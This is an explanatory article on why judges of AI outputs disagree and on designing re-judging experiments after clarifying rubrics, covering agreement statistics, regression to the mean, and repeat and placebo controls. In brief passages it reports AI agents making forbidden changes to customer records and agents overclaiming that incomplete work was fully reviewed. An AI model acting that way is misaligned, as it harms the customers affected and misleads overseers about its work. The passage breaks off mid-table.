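# Re-judging AI outputs after clarifying the task instructions or rubric

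## Why judges of AI work disagree, and what asking again can show

Much of what AI systems produce has no answer key. A person or another model has to decide which of two replies is better, whether a summary is faithful, or whether an answer is safe, and two judges often disagree about the same output. One way to find out why is to clarify what the task was for, have the same outputs judged again, and see how much of the disagreement goes away.

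*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of a request that leaves out what a judge needs to know. Suppose a chatbot has produced two answers. One praises coffee's antioxidants and its effect on alertness. The other is duller and warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure. Anna prefers the cheerful answer and Ben prefers the cautious one. Then both learn that the user has high blood pressure, and they judge the same two answers again.

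If Anna now switches to the cautious answer, she and Ben had probably pictured different users the first time. When Malaviya and colleagues gave judges this kind of detail, agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. If she stays with the cheerful answer because she skimmed past the line about caffeine, she has made a mistake, and more facts about the user will not help.

A *judge* is any person or language model that scores, labels or compares AI outputs; a language model in that role is an LLM judge. The *rubric* is the written list of criteria, or clauses, that a judge uses to score an output. *Guidelines* are the longer instructions given to labellers, with examples and rules for hard cases. *Intent* is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A *clarification* makes the rubric, guidelines or intent more explicit without changing the outputs. *Specification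 ambiguity* exists when the task or rubric has more than one reasonable reading and those readings lead to different verdicts. *Judge error* is a verdict that is wrong under the reading the judge should have applied.

A rubric can be ambiguous even when everyone knows who is asking. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost; the other picks a single option in at most twelve words. The rubric rewards all four of these qualities but gives no weights. The fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one permissible weighting and loses by the same score under another, so a judge who picks a winner has made an assumption about the weights that isn't in the rubric.

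*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures the ambiguity of a written rule by how much readers disagree when they apply it to concrete cases, on a scale from 0 for consensus to 1 for an even split. A careless reader can raise that score even when the rule is clear, so a definition that separates ambiguity from error needs to specify disagreement among reasonable readers.

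Judges' errors are easiest to see when the instructions leave little room for interpretation. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers whether responses were factually incorrect and carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more when the response sounded confident. LLM judges also make clear errors. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models exact scores on every criterion and told them not to name a winner when criteria conflicted. The models still named one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts.

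### Why the difference matters for supervising AI

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement over safety labels, each with a different remedy. Disagreement calls for training and quality control when judges misunderstood the task or made mistakes, a clearer policy when the wording was loose, and deliberation when people hold different values. Majority vote, the usual way of settling such disagreements, treats all three alike.

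Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, matched the treatment to the source of uncertainty in two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and rating the toxicity of online comments. Judges got more context for items that left them individually unsure, and deliberated on items where they disagreed. Both kinds of uncertainty fell by between 11% and 26% in the most uncertain tenth of cases. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment lowered one kind of uncertainty on average and raised the other.

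The same problem affects models trained on preference labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce what the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the method's assumptions, including that aggregating the labels of judges who disagree recovers the true signal. This assumption is reasonable when judges' errors are random. But when a prompt is ambiguous, a majority vote selects the more popular reading, and it doesn't correct mistakes that most judges make, such as trusting a confident tone.

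### What divides judges of chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two collections of human preference labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five judges scoring each response from 1 to 5. The paper was first released in 2024, so the responses come from models of that year or earlier. Leaving out pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences, they found judges on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the divided pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes.

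| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | 5% | 4% |
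| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs, mistakes | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%, and the rows within a class can't be added to get the class's share. In a typical underspecified prompt, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). Both responses do what the user asked, but one describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits.

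Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, such as a taste for brevity, and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on label variation, infers from this that fewer than 25% are due to pure annotation error, meaning labels that judges gave for invalid reasons such as sloppiness or a misread instruction. The table doesn't support that inference. The mistakes in its last row are mistakes in the responses. A judge who fails to notice one has made an error, but two judges who both notice it and weigh it differently may only lack a rule about how much it should count. The other rows can also include judge error, since a judge who picks the longer answer without reading it to the end would probably be counted under verbosity.

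Some of the disagreement in the style rows also comes from missing instructions rather than taste, because nobody had told the judges how long an answer should be. A rubric line preferring the shorter of two correct answers would settle many of these cases, but it would overrule some people's preferences.

In the same study, an LLM judge named a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs that had divided people (73.8%) as in pairs on which people shared a preference (73.1%).

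Later work mostly supports the view that much disagreement is not due to carelessness, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. At least two responses won a majority in 79% of the 107 prompts. This can happen when a question has more than one right answer. Malaysia's year of independence, for example, is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia as a whole. But the participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and judges who accepted responses at random at that rate would produce two or more majority-backed responses for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore shows that people accept many answers, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which ones.

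A much larger set of judgments comes from HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's medical answer meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In a subset labelled by type of uncertainty, the disagreement rate was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine was unsettled, the rate was almost the same as with no uncertainty, at 13.4%. On this evidence, disagreement is more common when the specification has gaps, but not when the medicine is hard. Yet the labels account for only about 3% of the variation, and more than one pair of physicians in ten disagreed even on the clear cases.

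*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a related pattern for LLM judges, which disagree with people mainly on texts that people also disagree about. The paper interprets this as a sign of ambiguity in the text or the guidelines. That may well be right, but difficult texts also lead to mistakes, and the correlation cannot show whether ambiguity or error caused the disagreement.

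### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose between answers A and B for 100 questions:

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna chooses A** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Anna chooses B** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 questions, or 75%. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Anna chooses A 60% of the time and Ben 55%. If they chose independently and at random at those rates, both would choose A on 33% of questions and both would choose B on 18%, so they would agree on 51%.

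*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction is largest when one label dominates. Two judges who each pass 90 out of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100 have a kappa of only 0.44.

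*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random. For the table above, it is also 0.49. Its advantage is that it works with any number of judges, with missing scores, and with scales on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against raw percentage agreement and recommend kappa for two judges and alpha when not every judge sees every item.

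In Zhang and colleagues' data, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers also independently assigned causes to the same set of pairs that had divided annotators. Their kappa was just under 0.6 on each dataset, so they too disagreed somewhat about the causes.

None of these numbers measures correctness. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence and pressed hard for agreement between judges. The judges did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

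### The two-step inference

Zhang and colleagues inferred causes by reading the divided pairs, but researchers can also ask the judges for their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four judges labelled 500 items and explained each label in one sentence. The explanations were then checked for validity in a second round. This is slow, and as Oesterling and colleagues point out, neither people nor language models reliably report how they reached a decision.

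Re-judging relies on the judges' behaviour instead. Say Anna and Ben disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, receive a clarification, and then disagree on 12. The basic inference is that the 18 disagreements that disappeared came from ambiguity in the specification, and that at least one judge was wrong in each of the 12 that remain. Each part of this inference holds only under certain assumptions.

**Nothing else changed.** Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that judge *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

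Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here μ is the true label, β an error that comes with the item, ρ a tendency the judge carries from item to item, and σ a one-time slip, as when a tired judge marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" false despite knowing it is true. Asking again draws a new slip for every judge, so some disagreements will vanish and others appear even if the instructions stay the same. Measuring this change requires a repeat control, a group of judgments made a second time without any clarification. Borgohain and Mariathas could not say how much of the physicians' disagreement was momentary, because no physician graded the same case twice.

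A clarification can also act as a reminder. The note about blood pressure can direct a careless judge to the part she missed. If Anna skimmed the caffeine warning before and reads it properly now, the disagreement that disappears was due to her error, but it would be counted as ambiguity.

**Clarification may not remove all the ambiguity.** Knowing about the user's blood pressure does not settle whether a short answer is better than a thorough one. If Anna and Ben still disagree about that, neither has made a mistake, and counting their disagreement as error would blame them for a gap in the rubric. Some gaps are hard to close because closing them means taking sides. Oesterling and colleagues cite an instruction that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes it more precise has to choose whose understanding of those words counts. The mental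 health specialists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) disagreed because they hold different clinical philosophies. A longer rubric could overrule those philosophies but probably wouldn't reconcile them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) allows that many items have several correct ratings, in which case scoring a judge against one "gold" label can mark a correct verdict as wrong.

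Agreement after a clarification doesn't show that the judges adopted the intended reading. After hearing about the blood pressure, Anna and Ben might both decide that the best answer is the one that most firmly tells the user to give up coffee, when the user wanted to know how much is safe. They would then agree, but both would be wrong because they share a misreading. In the sum that Chew and colleagues use, μ and β are the same for both judges, so they cancel when you subtract Ben's label from Anna's. An error that an item draws equally from everyone therefore doesn't show up in their disagreement. For the same reason, turning residual disagreement into an error rate requires a further assumption about how often judges go wrong together.

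Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a similar result with a panel of five LLM judges. They had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, rewrite the rubric clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, rose by 0.069. Their agreement with the experts, measured as a rank correlation, showed no sign of improvement (a change of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set beforehand.

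## How a re-judging experiment is set up and scored

Re-judging shows the effect of clarifying the instructions only if little else changes between the two rounds. Ordinary decisions about who judges which items can undermine this comparison, and so can the choice of agreement statistic.

### Choosing judges and items

If the same judges return for the second round, differences in strictness are less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the new instructions, because a strict judge is probably strict in both rounds. But people remember their earlier verdicts and may stand by them out of pride. There is a hint of this in *VariErr NLI*, whose four annotators reviewed their own first-round labels and each other's. They found errors of their own on 37.6% of the 500 items, while their colleagues rejected labels on 51.6%. Part of the gap may exist because each explanation had one author and three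 other people who could object to it.

A longer interval between rounds weakens people's memory of their first answers, but it also gives them time to change how they label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each person labelled 30 texts, worked through about 174 others, and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. The second time, they were faster (5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6) and used some labels differently, applying "Liking" 25% less often and "Labeling" 46% more often. The organisers held one question-and-answer session after the first 30 texts but didn't use example texts in it, so much of this shift probably came from practice.

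New judges have no earlier ratings to remember and defend, but one group of judges can differ a lot from another. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed in 62% of cases on whether stigma was present. In the next round, which included a newcomer, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A clarification issued between those rounds would have appeared to reduce agreement. Recruiting all the new judges at once and randomly assigning them to the old or new instructions avoids this problem.

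The choice is easier with LLM judges, because a model that starts a fresh conversation has no memory of its last verdict. The experimenter still needs to keep the model version and settings fixed, and to control the order in which the judge sees the two answers being compared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts very reliably but strongly favoured answers in one position. If the order changes between rounds, such a judge will change its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Showing every pair in both orders in each round avoids this problem.

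A re-judging experiment can cover every item or only the disputed ones. Re-judging only the disputed items takes less work and covers the items the clarification is meant for, but it can't show where the new wording turns agreement into disagreement. It also creates a statistical problem, which the next part explains. A reasonable compromise is to re-judge all the disputed items plus a random sample of the rest, giving each sampled item extra weight to account for the similar items left out.

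Judges should not know which items were disputed, since someone who knows may look for a compromise. They also shouldn't see earlier verdicts or learn what result the experimenter hopes for. The clarification needs to be final before the second round starts, because an experimenter who keeps editing it until agreement rises will eventually get that result, even if only by chance.

Items used to write a clarification are a poor test of it. If two judges disagreed about an answer and the new rule settles that disagreement, they will agree on that answer next time even if the rule doesn't help with any others. Randomly splitting the disputed items into one half for drafting and one half for testing avoids this problem, but makes the test smaller.

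### Why disagreement can fall on its own

Suppose Anna and Ben label 1,000 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Every answer has a clear correct label, nothing in the rubric is ambiguous, and each judge independently mislabels 10% of the answers. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the answers, or 180.

Anna and Ben now judge those 180 answers again with the same instructions. These answers are unusual only in that one judge slipped on each of them the first time. The slips in the second round are new, so they again disagree on about 18%, or 32 answers. Disagreement on this set has fallen from 100% to 18%. If they had received a clarification between the rounds, it would have seemed to resolve 148 of the 180 disputes, although there was no ambiguity to resolve.

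Judging the other 820 answers again reveals the mistake. If Anna and Ben do this, they will disagree on about 148 of them, and the total number of disagreements will still be 180.

This is *regression to the mean*. When cases are selected for an extreme result on a noisy measurement, their next measurement will on average be less extreme. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives an example from health insurance. Among chronically ill patients, the most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in one year, depending on their disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the next. The cheapest fifth went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. No programme for managing these diseases was running at the time. A programme for the most expensive patients would have appeared to save a lot of money even if it had no effect.

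For measurements that follow a bell curve, Linden gives the expected fall as

C × σ × (1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the first measurements, ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and C is the distance of the selected group's average from the overall average, in standard deviations. In a simulation with σ = $1,350, the average cost of the most expensive fifth fell by $1,417 when ρ was 0.25 and by $472 when ρ was 0.75. The spurious improvement is therefore larger when the measurement is less repeatable. But on skewed data from a real control group, the formula gave a change of 3.4 points, while the actual change was 8.3. Disagreements between judges don't follow a bell curve either, so measuring the effect is safer than calculating it.

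A *repeat control* does this. The experimenter randomly divides the disputed items, or the judges, into two groups. One group gets the clarification and the other gets the old instructions again. Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so the effect of the clarification is the difference between them. If a separate group isn't possible, a third round of labeling helps. Judges label everything once, relabel the disputed items with nothing changed, and then relabel them after the clarification. In the example, disagreement would go from 100% to 18% and then stay at 18%. Comparing the third round with the second gives the right answer here, but it doesn't account for practice or fatigue.

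An Estonian study shows how much agreement between annotators can rise without a clarification. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked three annotators to rate 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). They selected the 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, added 30 texts with smaller differences, and invited the annotators to rate all 250 again after four months. Two annotators, A2 and A3, did so. The correlation between their scores on these texts rose from 0.148 in the first round to 0.678 in the second.

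Gailit and colleagues report no new scoring guidelines between the rounds. They told the annotators that they wanted to see how ratings might differ after four months, but not that most of the texts had caused disagreement. By the second round, time had passed, the annotators had more practice, and the texts came in a single batch of mostly contentious cases. One annotator thought that a run of subjective texts might have made them look harder for signs of objectivity in the next one. Both annotators recognised a few of the texts, but neither remembered the scores they had given.

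Much of the apparent gain comes from the low starting point, which the researchers created by selecting the texts on which the scores were furthest apart. On all 1,000 texts, A2 and A3 had a first-round correlation of 0.627, close to the 0.678 they reached later. A1's correlations with the other two were above 0.5 on the full set but negative on the selected texts.

Regression to the mean may not explain the whole rise, though. A fourth annotator later rated all 1,000 texts under the original conditions. On the 250 re-rated texts, her scores correlated at 0.420 and 0.403 with the second-round scores of A2 and A3. If about 0.41 is the normal level of agreement on texts this difficult, regression would account for roughly half of the rise from 0.148 to 0.678. The rest might come from the extra practice, the shared batch, or a similarity in how A2 and A3 see these texts. With two annotators,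 it is hard to tell. Anyone who had issued a new guideline during those four months could easily have credited it with the entire gain.

In the social influence study, by contrast, Markiewicz and colleagues did not choose texts for the second pass because annotators had disagreed on them. Without that selection, agreement between annotators did not rebound much. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, even though the annotators kept only 65% of their technique labels from the first pass to the second.

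### How often judges contradict themselves

The size of the rebound depends on how often judges change their minds when the instructions stay the same. Researchers seldom measure this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

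In one test, sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later with the original instructions. All the items came from existing datasets and had high annotator disagreement. Workers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, only somewhat more often than two different workers agreed with each other (66.7%).

Suppose Anna and Ben disagree on a yes-or-no item and judge it again without any clarification. The dispute ends if exactly one of them switches. If each switches 25.8% of the time, independently of the other, that happens in 2 × 0.258 × 0.742 = 38% of cases. As a rough estimate, more than a third of the disputes would therefore disappear in a repeat control.

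Preferences between chatbot answers may be even less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall, in 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better, and in 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible and suggests that experimenters should record how strong each preference is. Ratings were fairly steady in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). When annotators saw some pairs of responses a second time, after a delay and in reverse order, their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

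Memory of the first round complicates all of these figures. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the interval between rounds grew, one over a range from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. The repeat control and the clarified round therefore need the same interval. If the control takes place after an hour and the clarified round after a month, the comparison will be unfair because the longer gap could itself lower consistency.

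LLM judges can change their verdicts on identical input even at a temperature of zero, which many researchers assume makes verdicts reproducible. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four LLM judges at temperature zero ten times on the same input. The flip rates differed so much that one judge's rate is a poor guide to another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts on two benchmarks, and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one of those benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%.

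*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average flip rates of 13% and 14% for two older OpenAI models at a temperature of 1. One of them reached 56% on a single reasoning question. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, its most consistent judge on a chatbot benchmark, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Newer judges can be more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete pieces of work by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. In 43 of the remaining 69, its verdicts split on whether the agent had claimed to have reviewed everything or had merely failed to mention the gap. Repeating the judgments before rewriting a rubric can therefore show which clause most needs clarifying.

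The repeat control has to use the disputed items themselves, because instability is concentrated in certain items and an average over the whole dataset is a poor guide to the disputed ones. If Anna and Ben from the earlier example never make mistakes on 80% of the answers and guess on the other 20%, their overall error rate is still 10%. But all their disputes are on answers where they guess, so on a repeat, disagreement on the disputed set drops from 100% to about 50%, rather than to 18% as in the earlier version.

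A repeat control measures how much verdicts change without a clarification, but it doesn't separate ambiguity from carelessness in the remaining disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that judges who disagree with each other but stick to their own views have different perspectives, while judges who also contradict themselves face an ambiguous or difficult item. They tested this by asking two researchers to classify the items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. The classifications didn't match the judges' patterns of consistency, and the two researchers often disagreed about them, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

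### The placebo control

Besides adding information, a clarification changes other conditions of the judging. Human judges who receive a revised rubric reread it, possibly for the first time in weeks, and infer that someone cares about their verdicts. An LLM judge receives a longer prompt, which may shift its verdicts regardless of what the added words mean. A control that repeats the judging with the old instructions can't account for these effects.

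Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by giving the control group a sham treatment. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, warns that studies tend to overstate effects when the control group gets no sham treatment or when the experimenters know what result to expect.

The equivalent here is a *placebo control*, an edit of the same size to wording that nobody disputed. Suppose the rubric for the coffee question requires the answer to suit the user and to be in English, and Anna and Ben disagree only about the first requirement. The real clarification adds two sentences saying that the user has high blood pressure and wants to know how much coffee is safe. The placebo adds two sentences about British and American spelling. Both versions come with the same note saying that the rubric has changed and asking judges to read it carefully.

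Some invented results show how to read such an experiment:

| Instructions in the second round | Disputed items still in dispute |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60% |
| Placebo edit | 52% |
| Clarification | 30% |

The content of the clarification accounts for 22 of the 70 percentage points in the fall from 100% to 30%. Another 40 points also appear when nothing changes, and the remaining 8 appear when judges reread a rubric with an irrelevant edit. Comparing only the results before and after the clarification would therefore overstate its effect.

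It is best to assign each human judge a single version, because people can't forget a clarification once they have read it. An LLM judge can apply all three versions to every item in separate conversations, which makes the comparison more precise. The placebo needs some care, because editing a clause that seemed settled can create new disagreement about it. Han and Kim's study of rewritten rubrics used a related control with randomly chosen clauses.

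### Three statistics, three answers

Even a careful experiment can end with an unclear result, because the usual measures of agreement can move in different directions. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), for example, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each conversation. The hardest was whether the agent had complied with the policy, and they agreed on only 65.0% of conversations.

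Im's procedure, planned in advance, allowed one meeting to align criteria, followed by one more round of independent labelling. At the meeting, the two annotators agreed that an agent complies if the final state complies with the policy, even if the agent made a misstep earlier and corrected it. They then relabelled all 120 episodes for compliance.

| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
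| Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Agreement improved moderately, stayed about the same or nearly doubled, depending on the row. All three figures are correct, but each is calculated with a different allowance for chance agreement.

Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement from the published figures:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

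Agreement corrected for chance was (0.650 − 0.317) / (1 − 0.317), or 0.49, before the meeting and (0.742 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306), or 0.63, after it. This is a rise of 0.14, while raw agreement rose by 9 percentage points.

The reason is that the labels had bunched. Only one set of counts fits the published statistics for the second round:

| After the meeting | Second annotator: complies | Second annotator: violates | Total |
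|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: complies** | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| **First annotator: violates** | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| **Total** | 83 | 37 | 120 |

One annotator marked 83% of episodes as compliant and the other marked 69%. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "complies" for 57.6% of episodes and on "violates" for 5.1%, giving a total chance agreement of 0.63.

In the first round the labels were closer to an even split. The annotators agreed on one label for 48 episodes and on the other for 30. In the 42 disputes, one annotator chose the first label 34 times and the other chose it 8 times. The same calculation gives a chance agreement of 0.49. Agreement exceeded chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 51 in the first round, and by 11 out of a possible 37 in the second. Kappa hardly changed because those fractions are almost the same.

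*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently, as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "complies" labels across the two annotators. Chance agreement is highest, at 0.5, when the labels split evenly, and approaches zero as the share of either label approaches 100%. The rationale is that judges guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided set of labels indicates few such items.

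In the first round, the more common label had an average share of 57.5%, so chance agreement under AC1 was 2 × 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.49, the same as under kappa. In the second round, the share rose to 76.25%, which lowered chance agreement under AC1 to 2 × 0.7625 × 0.2375 = 0.36 but raised it under kappa.

Neither kappa nor AC1 is right in every case. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes a batch of 100 posts with one case of hate speech. One annotator finds it and the other marks every post as harmless. They agree 99% of the time, yet kappa is 0. That looks far too low, although nothing in the batch shows that the second annotator can recognise hate speech. AC1 for the same labels is 0.99, which is high given that the second annotator missed the only hateful post.

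AC1 can also be high when judges don't read the answers. If Anna and Ben each approve a random 90% of answers, they will agree on 82%. Kappa is correctly 0, but AC1 is 0.78.

This matters for re-judging because a clarification often makes a rule more lenient or more strict. Im's outcome rule excused missteps that the agent later corrected, and as expected, both annotators marked more episodes as compliant. A change in kappa then reflects both how well the judges now agree and how the new rule redistributed the labels.

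Agreement on each label separately is more informative. After the meeting, the two annotators gave 57 "violates" labels in total, 26 of them on episodes that both labelled "violates". So when one annotator saw a violation, the other agreed 46% of the time. In the first round the figure was either 59% or 70%, depending on which label was more common, which can't be determined from the published statistics. Agreement on "complies" rose to 83%. Rarer labels also coincide less often by chance, so the lower figure for "violates" doesn't mean that the annotators got worse at recognising violations. But for someone using the labels to catch violations, the second round is less reassuring than the rise in raw agreement suggests.

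The relabelling was well designed in several respects. The two annotators fixed the new criterion before using it, relabelled every episode, and didn't keep repeating the exercise to reach a target. They didn't see which model had produced an episode or how the automatic evaluators had judged it. However, there was no repeat control, and they tested the criterion on the same episodes that had prompted it. Meeting to agree on a criterion also teaches each annotator how the other thinks.

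The sample is also small. The number of disputed episodes fell by 11, from 42 to 31. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in raw agreement is roughly −2 to +21 percentage points. Comparing the rounds episode by episode would probably narrow that interval, and Im has released the labels needed to do so.

### What to report

The full table of counts for each round, like the one above, is the most useful thing to publish because readers can calculate every agreement statistic from it, including ones the experimenter didn't choose. Without the counts, the minimum is to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected statistic such as kappa, and how often each judge used each label. Raw agreement alone overstates how well judges agree. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, raw agreement exceeded kappa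 by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 of their LLM judges.

A net change also hides movement in both directions. If 20 disputes end and 9 new ones begin, the net fall of 11 doesn't show that the clarification may have fixed one problem and caused another. Experimenters should report both counts for the clarified group and for each control group. The headline result is then the difference between the groups, with an interval that accounts for how the items are related. For example, Im's 120 episodes include several attempts at the same task, which tend to succeed or fail together. Im therefore calculated the intervals for comparisons between evaluators by resampling whole tasks.

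Readers also need to know how the experimenter selected the items, how long the judges waited between rounds, and exactly what the old and new instructions said. A few catch items help identify judges who weren't paying attention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical responses for this purpose.

A re-judging experiment needs to report correctness separately, measured against labels from whoever set the task or from people who know what that person wanted. The LLM judge in Im's main experiment gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 episodes but matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. It passed all 11 episodes in which the human annotators had confirmed that the agent made a forbidden change to a customer's records.

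## Telling judges what the user wanted

One way to clarify a task is to tell judges more about the request without changing the rubric, as in the coffee example from Malaviya and colleagues. They report a gain of 3 to 10 percentage points, but this range combines results from people and LLM judges, and from comparisons of identical answers and of rewritten ones. The effect on people alone is small and uncertain, while the effect on LLM judges is larger but harder to interpret.

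### Inventing a user for each question

The experiment began with 3,580 queries from five chatbot test sets. GPT-4o classed 76% of them as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (a query could fall into several classes). The rest of the experiment used only the 1,881 queries for which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged that a good answer would require knowing more about the user.

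For each query, a model wrote up to ten follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury" as possible answers. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models judged important, which left about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers, one per question, to form a short profile of a fictional user.

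To check these profiles, 251 crowdworkers reviewed the questions and answer sets for 154 queries. By majority vote, they considered about 76% of the questions important. They found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

Nobody with these profiles ever asked the questions, so there is no record of which answer the user would have preferred. The study can therefore measure agreement but not correctness.

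Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings:

| Setting | Models see the profile when answering | Judges see the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | No | No |
| Implicit context discovery | No | Yes |
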